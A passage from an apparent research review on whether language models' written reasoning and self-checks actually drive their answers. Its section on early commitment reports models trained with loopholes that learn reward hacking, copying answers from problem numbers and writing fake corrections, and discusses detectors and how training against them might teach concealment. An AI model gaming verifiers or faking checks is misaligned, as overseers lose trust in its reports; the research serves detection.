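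One problem is to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, tried one pair of values for a and b with n = 2 and found that it failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination, although the final answer, n = 1 only, is correct. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

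To find such cases, Arcuschin and colleagues kept only the responses with correct answers, used a language model to check the steps each answer depended on, and reviewed the flagged responses by hand. Reasoning models from all three developers made these leaps less often than the same developers' ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points overall. When the researchers generated new responses to problems with a confirmed leap, 65% contained a leap again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so the leaps were not random slips.

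If a trace has an invalid step and still ends on the right answer to a hard problem, something outside the written argument probably helped produce it. It could be a remembered result, a good guess from a few cases or calculation that the model didn't write down, but the traces can't show which. Arcuschin and colleagues expect such invalid steps to continue because an outcome reward scores all three the same as a full proof.

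Their other test used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" on the grounds that the two are in different hemispheres. It also usually answered "no" to the reverse question, on the grounds that the comparison means little for places so far apart. The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

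The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model without a thinking mode, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. The reasoning models seldom argued for a fixed answer in this way. But many of these questions need only a short chain of reasoning, so the rates may not be as low in long mathematical traces.

### Agents that can test their work

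An agent that works on a computer can run a program and see whether it fails, while a model that checks its own algebra has only its own judgment to rely on. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that carry out tasks by typing commands. Each model attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times.

Three language models read the record of each attempt and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests. This let them compare the results of the agent's own first round of checks with whether the solution was correct.

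In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent wrote a full proof and ran Coq, which rejected one of its steps. This led the agent to find that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. It replaced the step and ran Coq again, this time without an error.

Agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. The table gives the results for five of the models and the average for all ten:

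| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions in which checks showed an error | Solutions right when checks showed no error | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
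| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time on average. A clean result meant much less. GPT-5.5's checks passed about 92% of its right solutions but also about 50% of its wrong ones. Since 49% of its first solutions were right, the chance that a solution with a clean result was right is

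(0.49 × 0.92) / (0.49 × 0.92 + 0.51 × 0.50) = 0.64

Passing the model's own checks therefore raised a solution's chance of being right only from 49% to 64%. The weakest model in the table detected a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because its errors were more obvious. The stronger models were instead better at repairing the errors they found.

Work after the first complete solution added 25.4 points on average, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 points in the mathematics traces. GPT-5.5 had a net repair rate of about 58% by the formula used above. Detection and repair in the first round of checks account for only about 37% (0.496 × 0.755), so later rounds must have contributed substantially.

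The comparison with mathematics isn't quite fair, because a "first solution" here could be a draft that the agent already planned to improve, so some of the gain is ordinary work on an unfinished solution. The detection figures are also generous, because they count any error visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it. Even so, a gain this large would be hard to explain if the agents only appeared to check their work.

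Training can strengthen this behaviour. Luo and colleagues had three smaller Qwen3.5 models write first solutions, which the stronger GLM-5.2 then checked and repaired. They trained each smaller model only on the part GLM-5.2 wrote, using successful attempts. The average gain between first and final solutions rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points, compared with 24.0 points after training on complete attempts by GLM-5.2.

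Kang and colleagues, by contrast, failed to teach correction through examples. Luo and colleagues may have succeeded because, unlike in Kang's study, their examples started from the smaller models' own mistakes and the computer's output gave the models evidence of what was wrong.

An agent can also fail by answering before it has enough evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual search tasks. In one, the agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object, and before each action it writes down which cups could still hide it. A program tracks exactly which answers the evidence has ruled out.

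Depending on the model and task, untrained agents gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several possibilities. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward lowered accuracy on average. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a confirmed answer, so an agent can't learn from this reward when to stop looking.

Sin and colleagues instead rewarded agents for continuing to gather evidence while several answers were possible and for answering once the evidence was sufficient. The share of premature answers fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%, and accuracy rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. The trained agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones given the same amount of evidence, but they gathered enough evidence more often. The method requires a simulator that can work out every answer still consistent with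 the evidence, which is easy for a row of cups but seldom possible for a mathematical proof or a large program.

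## Altering the trace: how much of the written reasoning is used

Reading a trace can show that a self-check left the answer unchanged, but not whether the answer depended on the trace. To test this, researchers cut traces short or change steps in them and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the trace short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* proposes two measures. For the first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), the researchers take a trace of T tokens, keep only the first k and make the model answer immediately. They record p_k, the probability the model then gives to the answer it originally reached. With the full trace, this probability is p_T. CIR is the average distance between the two over all cutting points:

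CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model working on the pens problem gives 408 a probability of 0.1 during the first half of its trace and 0.9 from then on. JS(0.1, 0.9) is 0.53, so CIR is half of that, about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, CIR is 0 and the trace makes no difference to the answer.

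The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense to someone else. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise

This test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, so a low average is a bad sign. The two measures can also give different results, because a model may depend on notes that are too vague for a reader to follow, or write a clear derivation that it doesn't use.

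The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Tasks whose traces were vague or unused at the start rarely improved. In matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could rise while the trace shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. In an extreme case, by the end of Llama 3.2-3B's training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its whole trace was the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format.

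To check that such traces were dispensable, the researchers trained the model again on the same tasks to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This strongly supports the measures because the comparison involves no truncated traces.

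CIR and SR both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, which are closer to ordinary RLVR training than most of the puzzles, accuracy rose almost that much, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. An outcome reward can therefore make a model depend more on its trace when the task is hard to learn any other way.

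CIR can understate how much the reasoning mattered when a trace repeats its checks. If the model in the example above doubled the length of its trace by confirming 408 several times, CIR would fall from 0.27 to 0.13, though the original calculation would matter as much as before. Such padding can't explain the futoshiki trace, but it could lower the scores of long traces with many confirmatory checks.

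### Two ways to make the trace matter

The researchers then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including small sudokus and matrix rotation. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a few traces written by a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. The scores after reinforcement learning were roughly as follows:

| Traces used for fine-tuning | CIR | SR |
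|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the fine-tuning and reached 50% to 63% with larger sets of traces. The model could evidently learn to solve these puzzles step by step, but training on the outcome reward alone hadn't produced a usable method, perhaps because the model almost never generated a trace good enough to reinforce.

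The other remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + CIR (or SR)

Adding either reward generally raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing any paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, since they give no information about how to solve the task.

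### Changing one step

CIR gives one number for a whole trace, whereas Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately. They stop the trace right after a step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it reached with its full trace. Then they repeat this after changing the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3, or after deleting the step if it has no numbers. The step's effect is the difference in confidence.

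They measure this effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|) / 2

Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and then checks that 408 / 24 = 17. Its confidence in 408 might be:

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check changed | Effect |
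|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Changed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105. The check would seem to do nothing if we looked only at the first row, since the model already has the answer there. The second row shows that the model can rely on the check when the earlier work is wrong. The formula ignores the sign of each effect, so a step that misleads the model also counts as used.

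Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that changing the step moves the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Garbling the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth.

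A sound step can have a low score. The original check was correct, and a person who verifies a correct result doesn't change the answer either. But a person who saw the check fail would normally become less sure, and this model's confidence hardly changed when the numbers were garbled. We can't tell from the score whether the model treated the garbled numbers as a slip and disregarded them, or ignored the check altogether.

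The method also undervalues early steps. Two steps into a forty-step solution, a model may be barely able to predict the final answer, whether the second step is right or wrong. Its confidence then barely changes, so the step scores near zero even if all the later work builds on it. This may be one reason later steps score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

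They tested the scores by deleting steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and asking the model to answer again. Its accuracy barely fell when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. However, they deleted steps only after the model had written the full traces. If "17 × 20 = 340" is deleted and "340 + 68 = 408" is left, the model can still reach the answer because the later step repeats the earlier result, but it might not have been able to write the later step without the earlier one.

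Another experiment deals with this better. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed, then had it solve new problems. On MATH, its traces shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper mistakenly calls this a 66% reduction), and accuracy stayed at 88%. On GSM8K, the traces became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So on problems of this difficulty, the model could do without a good part of what it used to write.

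Zhao and colleagues also tried to control whether the model used a step. They computed a direction in its internal states by subtracting the average state at zero-scoring steps from the average at very high-scoring ones. They then shifted the model's state in this direction while it read an altered step it had previously ignored. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, this made the answer wrong in 50% to 56% of cases, compared with at most 4% for a random shift of the same size. In a similar Llama model, it did so in 14% to 38% of cases.

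They used the same push on self-checks. They chose cases where the trace contained a correct check, but the model had followed errors in earlier steps and answered wrongly. Pushing the model to use the check corrected up to 51% of these answers at the best layer. This suggests that a model can fail to use a correct check it has written, yet still be able to use it. But some of the 51% may have little to do with the check. When the researchers pushed models the opposite way, to disregard a misleading step, random pushes alone corrected 21% to 77% of the wrong answers.

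### Hard problems and the need for a trace

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need a trace, so the results above should depend on how hard the problems are. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by inserting an error into one step of a correct solution, removing the steps after it and letting the model continue. Unlike a forced answer, this gives the model a chance to correct the error. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong final answer on GSM8K, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

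| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any tampering, Gemma's accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so planted errors led to wrong answers more often where the model was weaker. The type of error does not seem to explain this difference, although the errors planted in GSM8K were changes to numbers and operations and most of the others were false statements. False statements in GSM8K solutions led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in long arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Among MMLU subjects, which all have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a category called global facts.

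The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high because the automatic scoring misread some right answers. In a random sample labeled by people, the rates for Gemma were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. The order is the same as with automatic scoring, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is much smaller.

A wrong answer fairly clearly means that the planted error affected the result. A right answer could mean that the model ignored the step or that it corrected the error. Language-model judges could not reliably distinguish the two. Depending on their instructions, they classified 4% to 89% of the right answers as cases where the model had silently ignored the error. Models are presumably also worse at detecting errors on hard problems, so the rising rates may partly reflect weaker checking rather than greater dependence on the trace.

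The low rates for the DeepSeek model could mean that learning from a reasoning model's traces made it better at catching errors, as Jia and Mu suggest. But the planted errors were in the explanation the model writes after its trace, and it may already have reached an answer by then.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, reached a similar conclusion about difficulty with much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. To follow each trace, they trained a probe (a small classifier) on the model's internal activity to predict the final answer, made the model answer early, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the text so far had committed to an answer.

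On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so some of the text was unnecessary even on the hard questions.

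In the same study, backtracking and sudden realizations ("aha" moments) also occurred almost exclusively in traces in which the probe's prediction shifted a lot. The models therefore seem to write such passages when they are really undecided. Results were inconsistent on whether the passages come at the same point as the shifts.

The probe also helps with a common objection to forced answers, which is that a model rarely has to stop mid-thought and answer, so its reply may be a poor guide to what it has worked out. A probe reads the model's state without interrupting it. Forced answers were less accurate relative to the probe in the smaller DeepSeek models than in the largest, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the cause. If so, forced answers make a small model look more dependent on its trace than it is. That bias would raise CIR scores, so it would be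 unlikely to explain the near-zero scores in the ReasoningGym experiments.

### Explanations written after the answer

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, had models answer before writing any reasoning. They inserted a few stray words or characters into the question, chosen to disrupt the explanation without changing the answer. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. Given the altered question, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still answered 16, but in its explanation it counted two of the balloons twice and reached 18. It then wrote "Wait, hold on" and pointed out the mismatch.

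Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the inserted text produced a right answer with wrong reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases on average. Tiny changes to the model's internal representation of the question did so in 5.8% to 15.2%. Carefully chosen insertions succeeded only somewhat more often than random ones (14.7% versus 10.0% for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K). In every model, the answer itself became wrong more often than it stayed right with wrong reasoning.

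Jiang and colleagues take their results as evidence that answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. But much of that separation comes from the experiment's design, in which the explanation is written after the answer and so can't have helped to produce it. The experiment shows how fragile such explanations are, but it has little bearing on a trace written before the answer.

The models' low accuracy on the unaltered questions may be more telling. When they answered before reasoning, they got only 10% to 25% of the GSM8K problems right. Gemma-2-9B, which is only slightly larger, got 86.5% in Jia and Mu's tests when it could reason first. Planted errors had less effect on GSM8K than on the other sets, so a model can need to write out its steps and still recover when someone corrupts one of them.

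### Early commitment as a sign of a shortcut

If a model copies an answer from a hint, it should be able to give that answer long before the end of its trace. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called TRACE, which cuts a trace at several points, forces the model to answer at each, and plots the average reward against the share of the trace kept. The TRACE score is the area under this curve.

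Suppose the pens problem has the index number 408, and a model has learned to copy such numbers. If its trace is cut off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, the model might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98. A model that works the problem out might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at the same points, for an area of about 0.28. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning, because they assume the model did not cheat before that training.

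They trained models on mathematics problems with one of two loopholes. Either the correct answer appeared as the problem's number, or the verifier accepted any negative number. For programming problems, either the prompt contained the solution with an instruction not to use it, or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". To determine whether a response used a shortcut, they gave the model a wrong hint or scored the answer again with a correct verifier.

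One of their examples shows how convincing a false self-check can be. Problem number 24 asks how many irregular triangles can be formed from the corners of a cube. The trained model first reaches a wrong number, then appears to correct itself and ends on 24. When forced to answer early, it already gives 24. Without the problem number in the prompt, it doesn't make the correction and answers 48. To someone reading the trace, this would look like a check that fixed a wrong answer, but the model had changed its answer to match the problem number.

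Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with language models that read the traces and looked for signs of cheating. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that really are shortcuts (precision) with the share of shortcuts that get flagged (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on problems with hints, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter reader scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored below 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics training problems contained hints.

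TRACE needs several sampled answers at each cut, and it needs the verifier to score them. Zhang and colleagues, whose index-number and multiples-of-5 experiments appeared earlier, wanted a measure without these requirements. They force an answer after each step and look only at the model's probabilities for the first token of that answer:

confidence = Σ p log p

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary. It is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability and far below 0 when many tokens are plausible. As in TRACE, the score is the area under the curve. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

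| Task and loophole | GPT-4o reading the trace | TRACE | Zhang and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer given as index | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, multiples of 5 accepted | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, answer placed in prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, answers containing "2" accepted | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

The new measure took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per question, while TRACE took nearly 4 seconds. In this comparison they were about equally accurate in mathematics, but TRACE was better for a Llama model with the index hint (0.937 against 0.890). Both methods detected shortcuts well in mathematics but made many more mistakes in code. An F1 of 0.75 could mean, for example, that a quarter of the flagged responses are honest and a quarter of the shortcuts are missed. The researchers also chose each method's threshold using labeled examples, which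 someone looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have.

The larger difficulty is that a model also commits to an answer early when a question is easy for it, as with 24 × 17. DeepSeek-R1 could answer many MMLU questions almost immediately, without a hint or faulty verifier, and either detector might flag those responses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only problems that require a trace, and that a habit of overthinking would raise the scores of honest responses. They suggest measuring this effect on problems known to have no loopholes. In their experiments, the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat or fell during training, but these models were working on hard mathematics. Many of the honest responses in their tests also came from a different model or from questions without a loophole, which makes them easier to separate from the shortcuts.

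Tests that alter the trace could miss shortcuts that take some work. When Wang and colleagues disguised the hint as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, models still learned to use it, but more slowly. The models then had to work out the hint in the trace, where another model reading the text could more easily catch them. It may therefore work best to use both kinds of detector together.

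Using early commitment as a training signal is riskier than using it to inspect a finished model. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach models to hide a shortcut until the trace is complete, though they haven't tested this. The CIR bonus described earlier creates a similar incentive because it rewards the model for being unsure of its answer until late in the trace. A high CIR after such training is therefore weaker evidence that the model needed its reasoning. The accompanying rise in SR is more reassuring because that score depends on whether another model can follow the steps.

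## Inside the network: how a self-check is computed

A self-check ends in a verdict, such as "this works". Cutting or altering the trace can show whether the answer depends on that verdict, but not how the network reached it. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network computes the verdict in one simple kind of check.

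Qwen2.5-3B was trained on a puzzle called CountDown, using DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe of rewards for accuracy and format. The model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target number.

Training made the traces very uniform. The model lists attempts and marks each one either "(this works)" or "(not 28)", with the target in place of 28. These are its attempts to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40:

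| Attempt | Result the model wrote | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

Because of this format, the verdict always comes at a known place: the word after the opening bracket is either "this" or "not".

### From the verdict back to the target number

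Lee and colleagues recorded the network's internal state just before that word and trained a linear probe at each layer. Each probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, so its weights define a direction that separates one verdict from the other. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate. The labels were the model's own verdicts, so this shows that the verdict can be read from the state, not that it is right.

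Adding the direction to the state changes what the model writes. In one example the target was 46, and the model had correctly rejected an attempt that came to 52. With the "success" direction added, it wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" and submitted that equation.

Lee and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network that write this direction. In each layer, the MLP adds a weighted mix of fixed vectors to the state, and each vector makes certain words more likely. The researchers picked out the vectors closest to the probe's two directions, success and failure. Many of them promote words such as "correctly" and "yes", or Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". When the researchers switched off only the success vectors, the model became less certain but still tended to write "this". Switching off the failure vectors as well worked better, because an inactive unit in this network has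 a slightly negative output, which reverses the sign of its vector, and a reversed failure vector promotes success.

Attention mattered more. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and copies in information from each in proportion to its weight. Lee and colleagues looked for heads that put at least 10% of their weight on the target number in the prompt when the trace had just reached a correct solution. They found 33 such heads among the model's 576, though an appendix gives 25.

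They then used ablation, switching off part of the network to see what the model can no longer do. They tested the model on 300 problems that it had solved and recognized as solved. With the 33 heads switched off, it nearly always rejected the solution it had just found and kept searching.

To narrow this down, the researchers ranked the heads by how strongly each head's weights would activate the success vectors, and switched them off in that order. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to reduce the activations of most success vectors in later layers to near zero or below. So the path seems to run from the target number in the prompt, through a few heads in the middle of the network, to vectors that promote words for success.

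Six other ways of ranking the heads gave larger sets whose removal also disabled the check, and one of the three heads appears in all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore call the three a critical component and don't claim to have found the whole circuit. The test also covered only correct solutions. Without the heads, the model outputs "not" for a right answer, as would be expected if it rejects by default and accepts only when it receives a signal of a match.

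### A comparison without an audit

Anyone who checks a CountDown attempt has to compare the result with the target, because the target determines which results are acceptable. The rule therefore uses a relevant feature, and in that sense it is a proper part of the check rather than a shortcut.

A full check would also confirm the arithmetic. In the first row of the table, the model wrote 40 − 14 − 20 = 10 − 20 = −10, although 40 − 14 is 26, which it got right on the next line. It rejected −10 because −10 isn't 28. The true value, 6, isn't 28 either, so the rejection was still correct.

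Another printed trace, in which the model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38, ends less well. The model wrote 87 − 38 − 3 = 116 − 3 = 113 and correctly rejected 113 as not equal to 46. But it had miscalculated a correct solution, since 87 − 38 − 3 is 46. None of its four remaining attempts returned to that equation.

In both traces, the self-check seems to compare the written result with the target without verifying the calculation. This is an inference from two examples, and Lee and colleagues don't report it as a finding. The ablation can't settle it, because other parts of the network might check the arithmetic when errors are less visible. The examples also don't show how often such mistakes happen.

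### Errors that agree with each other

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues tested this kind of weakness directly in *The Validation Gap* (2025). They gave four small instruction-tuned models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) short word problems with worked solutions and asked them to judge whether each solution was valid. None of the four is a long-trace reasoning model trained by RLVR, so the results may not apply to such models.

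Suppose Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution could go wrong in three ways:

| Equation | Final sentence | Do the two results match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16 | Jane has 13 apples | No |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | Jane has 16 apples | No |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | Jane has 16 apples | Yes |

When only one of the two numbers was wrong, accuracy ranged from about 59% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its math version. To score, a model had to label both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart correctly. When the same wrong number appeared twice, accuracy fell to 12% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3% for its math version, 12% for Llama-3.2-3B and 41% for Phi-3-Mini. Yet all four models added the numbers perfectly when they had to complete the equation themselves.

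Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to attention heads they call consistency heads, which react strongly when the digits of the equation's result match those in the final sentence. The digits match whether both places contain 16 or both contain 13, so the solution passes either way.

To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers used activation patching, the method Yan and colleagues used to look for recall in Qwen. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on a solution with 16 in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from a solution where only the equation was wrong, amplified about threefold. The model then detected many more of the errors, and the other models responded similarly. This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict. But the patch supplied the signal for a mismatch, so the model need not have noticed that 5 +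 8 isn't 16.

The models don't use the sum they can compute, apparently because it comes too late. The comparison happens in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher ones. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, where a probe already reached substantial accuracy in the middle layers, and it was also the best model at catching repeated errors. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

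A reasoning model may also be able to get the sum to the early layers by writing it down. If it recalculates 5 + 8 and writes 13, that number is now in the text, where even a crude comparison with 16 will reveal the mistake. Writing out a check could therefore turn surface matching into a real test, as long as the model recalculates the result instead of copying it. This is a conjecture based on the two studies together, and neither tested it.

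### What training adds

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the CountDown check. When Lee and colleagues gave the base model five worked examples in the prompt, it could solve the puzzles in the same format. Switching off the heads that attend to the target still nearly always made it reject correct answers, at least at first. Switching off just the three heads from layer 17 had only a partial effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. But they had selected those three heads in the trained model, so a weaker effect in the base model is not very surprising.

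Some form of consistency checking may arise from ordinary next-token training. In the synthetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026), models learned to encode whether two expressions agreed, and this appeared as uncertainty in their predictions.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that become active during later training by comparing the circuits of base models with those of the same models after supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces added many heads, most of which stayed. GRPO added few, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated. This fits the view that GRPO mostly adjusts what the base model can already do.

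It is less clear that the new heads do any reasoning. Park and colleagues switched off five to ten of them in two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces:

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| | New "reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| | Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% |
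| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| | New "reasoning" heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| | Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |

The smaller model got worse without the new heads, but on AMC it lost even more without the old ones. The larger model got better at AIME without the new heads, though a change of 3.3 points on AIME is a single problem. The researchers found the heads by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular", so some of the heads may have more to do with the style of a reasoning trace than with its content.

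*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) uses probes to find heads whose activity distinguishes behaviours such as verification from ordinary steps. This method, too, finds heads that are active during checking, but they may not be the heads that do the checking.

Measuring a check's mistakes shows more directly what reinforcement learning does to it. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, using tiny transformers of 1 to 16 million parameters trained on multiplication and sudoku. The model marks each step right or wrong after producing it, and retries any step it marks wrong. The researchers first taught it to do this from labeled examples, then applied GRPO with an outcome reward.

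On multiplication, GRPO made the models reject fewer correct steps but accept more incorrect ones. Accuracy rose on problems of the size used in training and hardly changed on longer ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models had become more likely to accept steps without getting better at checking them. In some settings GRPO also made the models check more often, so more frequent checking doesn't necessarily mean better checking.

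Their theory explains why this pays. Suppose a solution needs n steps, the model proposes a correct step with probability q, and its check wrongly rejects a share r of correct steps and wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect ones. The expected number of attempts is

n / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f]

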